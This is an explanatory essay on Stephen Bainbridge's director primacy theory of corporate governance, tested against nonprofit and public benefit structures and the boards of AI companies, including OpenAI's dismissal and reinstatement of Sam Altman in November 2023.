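# Stephen Bainbridge's Director Primacy Theory and the Boards of AI Labs

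## Bainbridge's argument that the board should decide

Director primacy is a theory of corporate governance, the rules that determine who runs a company and for whose benefit. Stephen Bainbridge, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed it in a series of articles from 2002 onward and restated it in his book *The New Corporate Governance in Theory and Practice* (2008). He argues that final authority in a corporation belongs to its board of directors rather than to its shareholders or executives. In his view, the board should use that authority to increase the shareholders' wealth.

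Bainbridge had large, publicly traded American companies in mind. Boards have since become controversial at a different kind of company, the developer of advanced AI. OpenAI's board fired its chief executive in November 2023 and reinstated him within days, and at Anthropic a trust with no financial stake elects most of the directors. Whether an AI company's board should have the final say depends partly on the reasons for giving any board that power.

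### Shareholders, directors and officers

Shareholders (Delaware lawyers say "stockholders") put money into a corporation in return for shares. The shares normally carry a vote and a claim on whatever remains after the company has paid everyone else. Directors sit on the board and act by majority vote. Officers, such as the chief executive, run the business under the board, which can hire and fire them. Directors owe the corporation and its shareholders fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act with care and loyalty on another's behalf.

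Scholars argue about Delaware's corporate statute because Delaware has attracted more incorporations than any other American state. Under Section 141(a) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, a board manages the business and affairs of every corporation, or directs their management, unless the statute or the company's certificate of incorporation (its charter) provides otherwise. Shareholders elect the directors, and the holders of a majority of the shares can usually remove them with or without cause. If the charter allows one class of stock to elect certain directors, only that class votes on whether to remove them without cause. Shareholders also approve or reject a few major transactions, but they have almost no power to initiate anything themselves.

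Many scholars regard this separation of ownership and control as a defect. Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means gave the classic account in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), arguing that people who manage other people's money may spend it on themselves. Bainbridge acknowledges this risk. He imagines a board choosing between buying a $100 million corporate jet and paying the same sum to shareholders, and expects that some boards will buy the jet. But he still calls the separation the "unique genius" of the American public corporation. He relies on the legal scholar Walter Werner, who found that ownership and control were already separate in the banks and other public companies of the early republic. Bainbridge reasons that an arrangement that old must have survival value.

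The inference also depends on the premise that states compete for incorporations by offering the rules investors want, which pushes corporate law towards efficiency. Bainbridge acknowledges that other scholars strongly contest this premise and asks his readers to assume it for the sake of argument. A reader who does not grant it can still accept much of what follows, but will not treat the age of board control as evidence that it works.

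### Means and ends

Bainbridge's 2003 article in the *Northwestern University Law Review*, "Director Primacy: The Means and Ends of Corporate Governance", separates two questions that scholars often treat as one. The question of means is who has the final say. The question of ends is whose interests prevail when the decision-maker can favour one group only at the expense of the others. The main theories of the corporation differ in their answers.

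| Theory | Means: who decides | Ends: for whose benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Director primacy | The board | Shareholders |
| Shareholder primacy | Shareholders, with directors as their agents | Shareholders |
| Team production | The board, as mediator | All who invest in the firm, including employees and creditors |
| Managerialism | Top executives | Managerialists disagree |

Blair and Stout set out the team production theory in *A Team Production Theory of Corporate Law* (1999). They agree with Bainbridge that the board is in charge but disagree with him about its purpose. They argue that the members of the productive team, including employees, in effect hire directors to stop one another from shirking or taking more than their share. Bainbridge thinks this is backwards, because in his view the board hires the team members.

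Someone can therefore accept one part of director primacy, that the board should decide, while rejecting the other, that its goal should be shareholder wealth. This matters for nonprofits and public benefit corporations, where the law gives the board a different goal. Bainbridge also argues for the shareholder wealth goal differently from how he argues for the board's authority. He treats the goal as part of a bargain in which shareholders supply equity capital and the firm undertakes, in exchange, to maximise the value of their leftover claim.

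### From Arrow to the board

Bainbridge's case for the board starts from the work of the economist Kenneth Arrow, whose *The Limits of Organization* (1974) describes two ways an organisation can make decisions. One is consensus, in which members combine their individual preferences, for instance by voting. The other is authority, in which a central decision-maker receives information and makes choices that bind everyone. Bainbridge calls the power to make such choices without the consent of those they affect "fiat".

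Consensus is easy to reach when people have similar knowledge and interests. An ordinary partnership meets these conditions because the default rules give each partner one vote, an equal share of the profits and equal access to information. Authority suits an organisation whose members differ in both knowledge and interests. In *Micro-Symposium on Competing Theories of Corporate Governance*, a collection of short essays from a 2014 conference, Bainbridge argues that the shareholders of a public company differ in both ways.

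First, small shareholders have little reason to inform themselves, because company disclosure documents are long and difficult and a small shareholder's vote hardly ever changes a result. In an invented example, Maria owns 200 shares, worth $50 each, in a company with 100 million shares. The board asks shareholders to vote on a merger, and the right decision will add 2 percent to the share price. Maria needs ten hours to study the papers and values her time at $40 an hour, so an informed vote costs her $400. The right result would bring her $200, so she would lose money even if her vote were certain to decide the matter. If her vote has a one in ten thousand chance of deciding it, her expected return on the $400 is two cents. The shareholders together have $100 million at stake, but almost none of them has a reason to read the papers. Bainbridge calls such shareholders "rationally apathetic".

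A large investor who owns a tenth of Maria's company, by contrast, stands to gain $10 million, easily enough to pay for the reading. To argue against letting large shareholders decide, Bainbridge therefore has to rely on shareholders' differing interests. Most shareholders want financial gain, but under uncertainty they disagree about how to get it. Some trade for the short term and others hold for decades. Shareholders in different tax brackets want different dividends, and some would let management invest spare cash in new projects while others want it paid out. Arrow argued that under these conditions it is more efficient to send all the information once to a central place and decide there than to send it to everyone.

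The argument so far supports having a central decision-maker, but that could be a powerful chief executive. In *Why a Board?*, a 2002 article, Bainbridge reviewed experiments on group decision-making and found that groups often make better decisions than individuals, under laboratory conditions that resemble those of a boardroom. Groups do better at critically evaluating proposals brought by someone else, which he considers the main task at the top of any complex organisation. He adds that a board provides oversight that a single person at the top would lack, because its members can watch one another.

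The evidence favours decisions by groups, but it does not show that the group should be the board. CNN Money's *Is corporate governance really broken?* (2006) reports an objection from Frank Gevurtz, a law professor at the University of the Pacific, that in most large companies the group that makes the main decisions is top management, not the board. An executive committee could offer the same benefits of group judgement. Only the argument from oversight clearly favours a board, and only if its members are willing to confront the executives.

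Finally, Bainbridge argues that the board's powers are "original and undelegated", so shareholders cannot take them back. He describes the corporation as a nexus of contracts, a web of agreements among suppliers of capital, labour and other inputs, in which the board is the party that contracts with all the others. The board hires capital from shareholders much as it hires labour from employees. On the agency view, by contrast, shareholders own the company and delegate their authority to directors. Bainbridge rejects this because he does not think a nexus of contracts is something that can be owned.

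That conclusion depends heavily on the metaphor of shareholders and employees as suppliers. Shareholders elect the board and employees do not, which is a large difference between them. Bainbridge explains the vote as a last resort for holding directors accountable, and says it would probably not exist if one could count on directors to pursue shareholder wealth faithfully.

### Authority against accountability

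If nobody can check directors, their errors will go uncorrected, and some will use their position for personal gain. Bainbridge accepts that accountability is essential, but holds that it always reduces authority. Arrow had argued that if B reviews every decision A makes, then B is the one deciding, and the organisation has only moved its problem from A to B. Bainbridge extends this argument to partial review, holding that shareholders who can overrule the board only on major questions still take over some of its authority.

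This is true, but weaker than it may sound. Arrow was describing review so strict and continuous that it amounts to a denial of authority, while occasional review leaves a board most of its authority. The argument shows that oversight has a drawback, but not how large it is. Bainbridge rightly asks only for a presumption in favour of the board's authority, with the burden of proof on those who would constrain it, and concedes that this will rarely settle a dispute over a particular reform.

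A court could be B, but under the business judgment rule judges decline that role. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* calls the rule the centrepiece of the state's corporation law. If most of the directors have no conflicting interest in a decision, and the board acts in good faith and with due care, a court will not second-guess the decision, even if it turns out badly. The rule also covers decisions to hire and fire executives. Courts typically intervene over a lack of care only when it amounts to gross negligence, and a company's charter may remove directors' personal liability for carelessness altogether, though not their liability for disloyalty. If a majority of the board has a conflict, the directors will generally have to show that the transaction was entirely fair.

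The rule follows readily from Arrow's point. A judge who asks whether a merger was wise is deciding on the merger again, usually with less business experience than the directors. But the judge can check whether the directors stood to profit personally without taking over the running of the company. In *Why a Board?* Bainbridge also explains the rule partly by arguing that judicial review damages the way a board works as a team.

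Courts thus remain a check on disloyal directors but do little about unwise decisions. Bainbridge relies largely on markets to discourage those. A badly run company pays more for capital and loses customers to competitors, and its directors and managers find it harder to get their next position. If the share price falls far enough, an outsider can buy the shares and replace the board. These pressures vary by company, and a takeover is possible only if the company has voting shares that an outsider can buy.

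The corporate law scholar Christopher Bruner saw a contradiction in Bainbridge's position. Bainbridge justifies shareholders' voting rights by pointing to how takeovers discipline boards, yet he also defends boards' right to resist takeovers. Bainbridge replied that the inconsistency is in the subject itself, because authority and accountability are both necessary but ultimately irreconcilable. That fairly answers the charge, but it doesn't settle how much a board should be allowed to resist takeovers.

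### Bebchuk's challenge

Lucian Bebchuk of Harvard wants shareholders to have much more power. In "The Case for Increasing Shareholder Power" (2005) he proposed letting them change the company's charter and authorise mergers and other transformative steps, which under existing law generally need the board's assent. He argues that directors control the agenda and have interests of their own. They may tolerate excessive pay, expand the company for their own benefit, or turn down a good takeover offer to preserve their independence, and they will not propose the changes that would stop them. Director primacy is vulnerable to this objection because a board's superior information is a good reason to trust it on business strategy, but a much weaker reason to trust it on rules that protect the directors' own positions.

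Bainbridge answered in "Director Primacy and Shareholder Disempowerment" (2006) with evidence from what investors buy. *Bebchuk's "Case for Increasing Shareholder Power"*, in which lawyers who advise boards attack the proposal, summarizes his reply. Companies going public could offer their investors extra powers, but almost none do, and informed investors keep buying their shares. If investors valued control as highly as Bebchuk supposes, founders could presumably raise more money by offering it. How much this proves depends on whether buyers pay attention to governance terms when valuing shares.

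He also replies that apathetic shareholders would not use the new powers, which would leave them to activists. In the 2008 book he describes the activists as mainly union pension funds and the funds of state and local public employees, whose aims other investors may not share. Shareholder power would then shift the problem of self-interested decision-making to the activists instead of solving it.

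The lawyers describe a case from late 2004, when Mylan Laboratories agreed to buy King Pharmaceuticals at a 61 percent premium. The hedge fund Perry Corp. owned seven million King shares and wanted the deal to go through, so it bought 9.9 percent of Mylan and hedged all the financial risk. Perry became Mylan's largest shareholder, though it had no economic interest in the company and stood to gain more the worse the deal was for Mylan. The lawyers think such vote-buying is probably common but admit that nobody can know its extent.

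Stout, one of Bainbridge's rivals, also thinks the board should decide. In *The Mythical Benefits of Shareholder Control*, she concedes to Bebchuk that board governance makes self-serving management worse, but she still expects shareholders to benefit overall because boards make efficient and informed decisions. She disagrees with Bainbridge about the board's purpose, since she and Blair want it to serve others as well as shareholders.

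### Passive boards and controlling shareholders

Both sides of that debate assume that boards actually govern. Fenner Stewart questions this in *Review Article* (2009), an extended review of Bainbridge's book. Stewart argues that if directors remain "rubber stamps" for the chief executive, director primacy is "managerialism with a twist". Protecting the board from shareholders and courts would then in practice protect the executives whom the board fails to supervise.

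Bainbridge defends his position by arguing that boards have changed. They are smaller than their predecessors, meet more often, hold more stock and have better information. They also increasingly meet without the chief executive. Stock exchange rules and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed after the collapse of Enron, required boards to be more independent of management. He grants that the change is incomplete and that some "imperial CEOs" survive. He therefore comes close to conceding Stewart's conditional claim and disputing only how often the condition holds. Formal independence does not settle how often it holds because, as Bainbridge notes, management can capture a board whose members are nominally independent.

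He therefore lists captured boards among the limits of his theory. He also writes in his 2008 book that director primacy's claims "fare poorly whenever there is a dominant shareholder", which excludes closely held companies, wholly owned subsidiaries, and public companies with a controlling shareholder. In these companies the statute still gives the board legal control, but whoever can elect the directors has control in fact. Berle and Means found that fairly small blocks of stock could be enough for control, and that only about half of the 200 largest American corporations of their day showed a complete separation of ownership and control.

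Bainbridge also confines the theory to the United States. He takes seriously the legal scholar Mark Roe's argument that American share ownership fragmented because politicians feared concentrated economic power and legislated against it. If Roe is right, board control may be the best arrangement for a country with dispersed shareholders but not the best one possible. Bainbridge claims only that director primacy explains and justifies more of corporate governance than any competing theory.

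### How far a board can sign its authority away

Section 141(a) allows a company's charter to limit the board. The Delaware Court of Chancery considered whether an ordinary contract could do the same in a case about the investment bank Moelis & Company. Before going public, the bank had signed an agreement meant to keep its founder, Ken Moelis, in control afterwards. In February 2024, the court held that several of the agreement's provisions were invalid under section 141(a), according to *West Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund v. Moelis & Co* (2024), an account of the ruling by the law firm Richards, Layton & Finger.

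The legislature responded within months. According to Potter Anderson's *Delaware Corporate Law 2024 Year in Review*, amendments that took effect on 1 August 2024 added section 122(18) to the *General Corporation Law*. A corporation may now, "notwithstanding" section 141(a), agree with current or prospective stockholders not to take specified actions, or to seek the approval of named persons first. The board sets the minimum that the company must receive in return. A court will not enforce a term against the company if it conflicts with the charter or would be unlawful in a charter. The section does not give management the same freedom, because under section 122(5) a contract that empowers an officer or agent to act for the company remains subject to section 141(a).

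On 20 January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the *Moelis* ruling because the stockholder had sued too late, about nine years after the bank signed the agreement. Delay is no defence if a contract is void, so the court first had to decide whether this one was. O'Connell and Lagoumis (2026), in *Moelis & Co. v. W. Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund*, explain that the test was whether the company could lawfully have achieved the same thing by any method, including ones it hadn't chosen. Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis* (2026) notes that the court did not decide whether the provisions were valid. Cooley, in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis* (2026), expects that stockholders will find such agreements harder to challenge.

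In Delaware, the board's authority is a default that the company can bargain away to investors. This fits Bainbridge's view of the corporation as a set of contracts better than it fits his wish to protect the board's discretion from gradual erosion. Jenner & Block's *Validity of Stockholder Agreements with Delaware Corporations* points out that directors' actions under such a contract can still be challenged as a breach of fiduciary duty.

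## How nonprofit and public benefit forms change the board's duties

### Why Bainbridge wants a single goal

Bainbridge would give the board wide authority but only one purpose, which is to maximise shareholder value. In *The Profit Motive* (2023), he argues that the law already requires directors to do this, and that it should. According to *In Defense of Putting Profits Forward*, a blog post on the book, he also wants directors to have "wide and substantially unfettered discretion" over how they do it. The book is a reply to "stakeholder capitalism", the view that companies should serve employees, customers and the public as well as shareholders. The Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives, had endorsed that view in 2019.

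In a chapter called *Why the Business Roundtable CEOs Should Have Stayed the Course*, Bainbridge argues that executives who are responsible to everyone "are responsible to no one". Suppose a board has to decide whether to close a factory that loses $5 million a year. It can justify closing the factory as serving the shareholders, or keeping it open as serving the workers and the town. Directors who really kept it open because the chief executive likes running a large company can give the same excuse, and nobody can show that they failed in their duty. If shareholder value were the only goal, they would at least have to explain how the losses will pay off.

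That explanation need not be very good. Courts rarely hold directors liable for failing to maximise shareholder value, because the business judgment rule keeps judges from reviewing the merits of a decision. A board can usually argue that loyal workers will be worth the money in the long run. The single goal is more useful to investors, who can compare the company's returns with those of its competitors but have no similar measure of how well a board has served everyone.

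Bainbridge also argues that shareholders and other groups would settle on shareholder value in a hypothetical bargain. Employees and lenders can write wages and interest into their contracts, while shareholders receive only what remains. The argument is less convincing for people who have no contract with the company, such as the neighbours of a polluting plant. Defenders of shareholder wealth usually rely on regulation to protect those people. Critics reply, as Yosifon (2025) notes in *Director Primacy to the Hilt in the Public Benefit Corporation*, that companies devoted to profit will also lobby for weaker regulation. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales add that some harms cost less to avoid than to repair. Their example, which the *Harvard Law Review* note *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) recounts, is that leaving coal unburned is more efficient than removing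 the pollution afterwards.

Bainbridge doubts that rewriting directors' duties would change much in any case. Only shareholders vote, so directors keep their jobs by pleasing them.

### Three legal forms

Since 2013, Delaware has let companies become public benefit corporations (PBCs), a form that changes directors' duties but not how they are elected. A PBC is a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit, such as a scientific or environmental one. A charitable nonprofit departs further from Bainbridge's model because it has no shareholders and may not distribute its surplus to private individuals.

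| | Ordinary Delaware corporation | Delaware PBC | Charitable nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What directors serve | Long-term value for shareholders | A balance of shareholders' money, the interests of those the company materially affects, and its stated public benefit | The charity's purposes |
| Who elects them | Shareholders | Shareholders | Often the directors themselves |
| Who can remove them | Usually the holders of a majority of shares | Usually the holders of a majority of shares | Often the other directors |
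| Who can sue over their duties | Shareholders, with no minimum holding | Shareholders who meet a minimum holding | The state attorney general or a director, but generally not donors or beneficiaries |

Sections 362 and 365(a) of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* require a PBC's board to balance the three interests, without assigning them weights. Under section 365(b), directors who are informed and disinterested satisfy their duties unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" the decision. The intended beneficiaries cannot sue, because the directors owe them no duty. Shareholders can sue over how the board balances the interests only if they hold, alone or together, at least 2 percent of the shares. At a private company worth $10 billion, that means a stake of $200 million. Once the same company lists on a national stock exchange, $2 million of shares is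 enough.

Yosifon concludes that the public benefit corporation (PBC) takes director primacy further than ordinary corporate law does, because its directors also decide how much weight to give each of the company's purposes. He adds that ordinary directors can be liable for a bad-faith failure to oversee the company, while PBC directors without a conflict of interest seem to escape this liability when the failure concerns how those purposes are balanced. He therefore expects some PBC boards to be bolder than ordinary ones. In his example, an AI company with an environmental purpose accepts severe local damage from powering the training of its models, because its board expects AI to help the environment later.

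The first written Delaware decision on PBC directors' duties came on 29 July 2026. MPower Financing, a PBC running short of cash, had accepted money from two existing lenders on terms that could raise their stake from about 25 percent to nearly 85 percent. When the directors of an ordinary corporation sell control, they must seek the best value reasonably available for shareholders, a duty known as *Revlon* after a 1986 case. The Court of Chancery held that PBC directors have no such duty, because that duty would contradict the balancing requirement (Greco and Guarnera 2026, *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*).

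The court then dismissed the shareholders' claim under section 365(b). The shareholders had conceded that the directors who approved the deal were disinterested, and had challenged only the search for better offers, not the board's overall balancing of interests. In *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco note that the court also suggested the directors' process would have survived stricter review. The ruling therefore gives PBC boards considerable protection but does not settle how they should weigh the three interests.

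Nonprofit directors answer to fewer people still. Latsonas (2026) points out in *The Punctilio of Humanity* that donors and intended beneficiaries cannot sue to make a charity use its money as they expected. Oversight falls largely to state attorneys general, though the IRS, the federal tax authority, also has a role. Leff, a scholar of nonprofit law, explains that the IRS can penalise a director or executive who takes an excessive benefit, along with board members who knowingly approved it. It is much more lenient when the benefit goes to an outsider, such as an investor in a joint venture with the charity, and in such cases generally trusts directors with no financial interest to decide what serves the mission.

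This is close to the business judgment rule, in that the authorities look for self-dealing and mostly leave unwise decisions alone. Leff approves, and thinks disinterested directors with a social mission and the final say offer the best chance of a true social enterprise. Both forms preserve the authority Bainbridge wants boards to have, but the PBC dilutes the goal by which he would judge them, shareholder wealth maximization, and the nonprofit replaces it.

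### The market checks that survive

A PBC still faces all the market pressures Bainbridge relies on, including a takeover if an outsider can buy enough voting shares. The main difference is that directors who decide to sell control need not choose the best offer for shareholders.

A nonprofit has no shares, so nobody can take it over by buying them, and there is no share price to reflect what investors think of its board. Donors can still stop giving, and customers and staff can leave. If the nonprofit controls a for-profit company, investors can refuse to put more money into that company, but they cannot vote out the nonprofit's directors.

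Most of these pressures reward profit. If a board gives up $100 million in revenue to avoid a danger to the public, investors lose the same amount whether or not the danger was real. A mission-driven board can therefore learn from the market how much money its mission costs, but very little about whether it is achieving that mission.

### The prediction that directors will do too little

In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) use the term "guardians" for directors who have a mission and whom investors cannot replace. They describe the usual prediction that guardians will do too little, citing the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita, who argued in 2023 that even creative governance structures would struggle to restrain the profit motive at companies that need so much cash. Tallarita has also observed that attorneys general are too busy and understaffed to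 police nonprofit directors adequately.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* develops this prediction from a theory by Hart and Zingales about public companies. In their model, a bidder offers to buy a "clean" company, planning to raise its profits by making it "dirty". Each small shareholder knows that their own decision will hardly affect the outcome, so even those who would prefer a clean company sell. Boards anticipate this and adopt the dirty strategy themselves to stay in control.

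Because AI start-ups are mostly private, the note traces the pressure on their boards to "superstakeholders", the employees and suppliers who own equity and whom the company cannot do without. OpenAI's employees, for example, could sell shares in February 2024 at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. An employee paid only a salary might prefer a cautious, stable employer, but one with equity gains a great deal if a risky strategy succeeds. Microsoft also had a stake in OpenAI's profits and supplied its computing power. Protecting the board from shareholders does not protect it from superstakeholders, who can threaten to leave or withdraw what they supply.

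The note discusses paying employees more shares if the company meets safety goals. According to the note, safety is hard to measure, and such awards typically run for three years, while some dangers may take decades to appear. The note also discusses raising money through bonds that the company need not repay if it meets its social goals, but expresses doubt that enough investors would buy them. The explanation is plausible, though it rests heavily on OpenAI and includes acknowledged speculation about what happened there.

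### Ben & Jerry's and the prediction that directors will do too much

Fried and Reiter accept that guardians may do too little but argue that they may also do too much. A company can tie a director's pay to profit far more easily than to the good of humanity. If investors cannot remove the guardians either, nothing stops them from harming both investors and the mission. Fried and Reiter call these guardians "agents without principals" and draw their main evidence from a case involving an ice cream company.

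When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's, a company with progressive politics, in 2000, it agreed to share power with an 11-member board. Unilever filled two of the seats, and the nine independent directors chose their own successors. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations. The board was primarily responsible for the social mission and the brand's integrity, and it could block uses of the trademark that it reasonably considered inconsistent with the brand.

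Unilever and the board kept their disputes largely private for two decades. The board says it persuaded Unilever not to close a Vermont factory in 2008. In July 2021, against Unilever's wishes, the board decided to end sales in the territories beyond Israel's 1967 borders, and Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract at the end of 2022. Fried and Reiter argue that Israeli anti-discrimination law made it impossible for the company to leave the territories while still selling in Israel.

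At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and the licensee, Avi Zinger, sued. Unilever settled with him in June 2022 by transferring the rights he needed to sell the ice cream indefinitely in Israel and the territories, under its Hebrew and Arabic names. Zinger came to own a business that he had run, before the board acted, under a licence that could lapse.

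The independent directors of Ben & Jerry's sued Unilever in 2022 and 2024. In 2025, Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate firm, the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum imposed a nine-year term limit that removed the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two other independent directors. The rest resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. In early 2026, the former directors asked a court for permission to challenge the changes.

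The evidence that the board defeated its own purpose is strong, though not complete. Zinger did not receive the English-language trademarks, and the directors' 2022 settlement with Unilever included $5 million for human rights groups and a promise to buy Palestinian almonds. The size of the harm to investors is much less certain. Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value around the time of the announcement, but it also published disappointing results then, and the headline of the news report that Fried and Reiter cite attributes the fall to commodity prices. Fried also discloses that he was an expert witness in a private arbitration related to one of the conflicts the paper describes. This is a reason for care where the parties contest the facts, such as whether the decision on Israel fell within the board's mission, though it doesn't refute the account.

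Ben & Jerry's is also an imperfect test of director primacy because its board never had the final say over the company. Unilever ran the business and could sell the Israeli operation over the directors' objections. Some of the damage may have come from dividing authority between two bodies with different goals, as Bainbridge's theory would predict.

### Hershey, Novo Nordisk and the limits of a few cases

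Fried and Reiter know of only three firms that combine profit-seeking investors with guardians whose mission may conflict sharply with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. At Anthropic, a large enough majority of stockholders can remove the guardians. That leaves two firms with fully protected guardians, and both had a public crisis. Two cases are too few to separate the effect of the structure from that of the people involved, especially since the structure at Ben & Jerry's had worked tolerably for twenty years. Fried and Reiter concede that such arrangements might work indefinitely, but reply that nobody can predict who the guardians will be in twenty years. That uncertainty gives investors good reason to be wary, but it doesn't show how large the risk is.

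A charitable trust whose trustees choose their own successors holds about 80 percent of the votes in Hershey, the chocolate company, and uses the income to support a school. A foundation appoints a majority of the directors of Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug company, and needs its profits to pay for medical research and other causes. Outside investors cannot replace the people in charge of the trust or the foundation, but Fried and Reiter expect only minor conflicts with investors because both bodies need the company to make money. They acknowledge that even the Hershey trustees' preferences can impose some costs on other shareholders.

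The contrast suggests that protecting directors from investors does not by itself cause a crisis, and that the danger grows when the mission requires giving up profit. This is broadly what Bainbridge's case for a single goal would lead us to expect. However, the comparison covers only a handful of companies in very different industries and measures success mainly by results for investors. If a foundation never has to choose between its mission and its income, its record is little evidence of how well guardians would make that choice.

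The dismissal and return of OpenAI's chief executive can support both predictions. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* treats the reversal as a sign that employees and Microsoft could pull a mission-driven board towards profit. Fried and Reiter focus more on the dismissal, which they think endangered investors and may have made the company less safe.

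## OpenAI's board and the dismissal of Sam Altman

### The capped-profit company

Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit whose directors chose their own successors. Donations did not cover the research the directors wanted to do, so in 2019 they moved the staff and business into a new for-profit company that could take investment, beginning with $1 billion from Microsoft. The nonprofit's directors kept full control of this company, as Fried and Reiter describe. Microsoft later committed up to $13 billion and held 49 percent of the company, but it had no board seat and no vote in choosing directors.

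The new business was a capped-profit company, in which investors and employees could receive profits only up to a certain multiple of their investment. Anything above that went to the nonprofit. For example, an investor that put in $10 million under a cap of 20 times could receive at most $200 million. If its share of the profits came to $500 million, the other $300 million would go to the nonprofit. Investors therefore had the usual reasons to want profit until the company became extremely successful. Beyond that point, the nonprofit held the claim to the remaining profits, which shareholders hold in Bainbridge's bargain.

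OpenAI warned every investor that it would be wise to view the investment "in the spirit of a donation". The company's duty to its mission came before any obligation to make a profit. That mission was to build safe artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities) that benefits all of humanity. According to Fried and Reiter, the directors seem to have had no legal duty to protect investors, and most of them could not hold a financial interest in the company. Bainbridge would give a board about as much freedom, but he would expect it to use that freedom to maximize shareholder wealth.

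### Five days in November 2023

The board had six members at the time. Altman was chief executive, Brockman was the chair, and Ilya Sutskever was chief scientist. The other three did not work at OpenAI: Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive; Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Sutskever sided with these three, which gave them four of the six votes.

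On Friday 17 November the board told Altman in a video call that he was no longer chief executive or a director. It said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". It appointed Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. Brockman resigned in protest. Microsoft learned of the decision minutes before the public did.

Microsoft publicly promised to keep working with OpenAI while privately pressing the board to take Altman back. Thrive Capital, another investor, also campaigned for his return. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die. One of them replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the board's mission. On Sunday 19 November the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft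 then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft, with colleagues from OpenAI.

On Monday about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter saying they would leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati signed it, as did Sutskever, who was himself a board member (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023, *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*). The board gave way on Wednesday 22 November, and Altman returned as chief executive. Every director except D'Angelo left, and two new directors joined him. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

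### Why the directors dismissed him

Early news reports described a clash between Altman's wish to release products quickly and the directors' fears about safety. The directors themselves have put more weight on trust. They explained their reasons under oath in Musk's 2024 lawsuit, in which he accused Altman and others of abandoning the charity he had helped fund. The case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026.

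Toner testified that the board acted on "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than on any single cause (Fortune, 2026). McCauley said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo to the board in 2023 accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He had spent about a year gathering evidence for it (Reuters, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026). He said he later changed sides to try to keep the company from being destroyed.

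These witnesses had reasons to defend the dismissal or to dislike Altman, and Sutskever and Murati have since founded competing companies. Murati's testimony is more persuasive because it favours neither side. She testified that Altman set executives against one another and undermined her in her job (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). She had still wanted him back, because OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" and the board had not followed a process that people could trust.

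The law firm WilmerHale had reached similar conclusions in a review that the new board commissioned and OpenAI summarised publicly in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the dismissal came from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not make his removal necessary. It also criticised the directors for acting in haste, without warning important partners or giving Altman a chance to respond. The new directors had an interest in a report that cleared the chief executive they were working with, which makes the finding that their predecessors acted within their authority more credible. However, OpenAI never published the full report. Shivon Zilis, a former director whom Musk's lawyers represented at the trial, complained that the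 public had not learned what really happened.

If WilmerHale is right, the episode is a weaker example of a mission-driven board sacrificing investors' interests than it first appears, because directors of an ordinary company would also worry about a chief executive who misled them. But honesty is hard to separate from safety at a company whose board exists partly to keep its technology safe. Musk's lawyers alleged that Altman released the model GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it did not need one. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and their paid expert witness, assumed that the allegation was true and said that no board could accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe.

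Sutskever still thought the dismissal was justified, but he criticised the other directors for rushing, for their inexperience and for accepting "legal advice that wasn't very good" (AI News, 2026). The specialists Atkins (2026) consulted for *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* put more of the blame on poor governance than on the lawyers. This seems right, since the directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman but had not prepared OpenAI's staff or its main partner, Microsoft, for the decision. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called their conduct "amateur city" and testified that he never got a clear explanation of Altman's alleged lack of candour.

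### Legal authority and the power to leave

Bainbridge does not appear to have commented publicly on the dismissal, but it is a good test of his theory. Much of what happened is what director primacy would predict. No court overturned the decision, and investors had no power to vote it down. The same directors who dismissed Altman reversed the decision, and they could legally have refused to. They had also confronted a powerful chief executive, which Bainbridge's critics say boards rarely do. Schizer told the jury that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is one of a nonprofit board's most important responsibilities.

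The directors still lost. In a Fortune commentary on the contest between the board's charter and the company's investors, Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote that "the capital won." The employees mattered at least as much as the investors. In Bainbridge's account the board hires both capital and labour, but in November 2023 Microsoft, which supplied capital to OpenAI, offered to hire its employees directly. Microsoft had money and computing power, and the staff knew how to build the models. If everyone who signed the letter had left, the board would have kept legal control of a company with about 70 employees.

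A defender of director primacy could answer that this was the market discipline Bainbridge relies on, and that he never claimed legal authority would protect a board from it. This is a fair defence of the theory's account of who holds legal power. But it gives little reason to think the board could put its mission ahead of profit, because many of the people threatening to leave owned equity that a collapse would have made worthless. Their motives were probably mixed, though. Murati's objection to the process was unrelated to the value of her shares, and others may have shared it.

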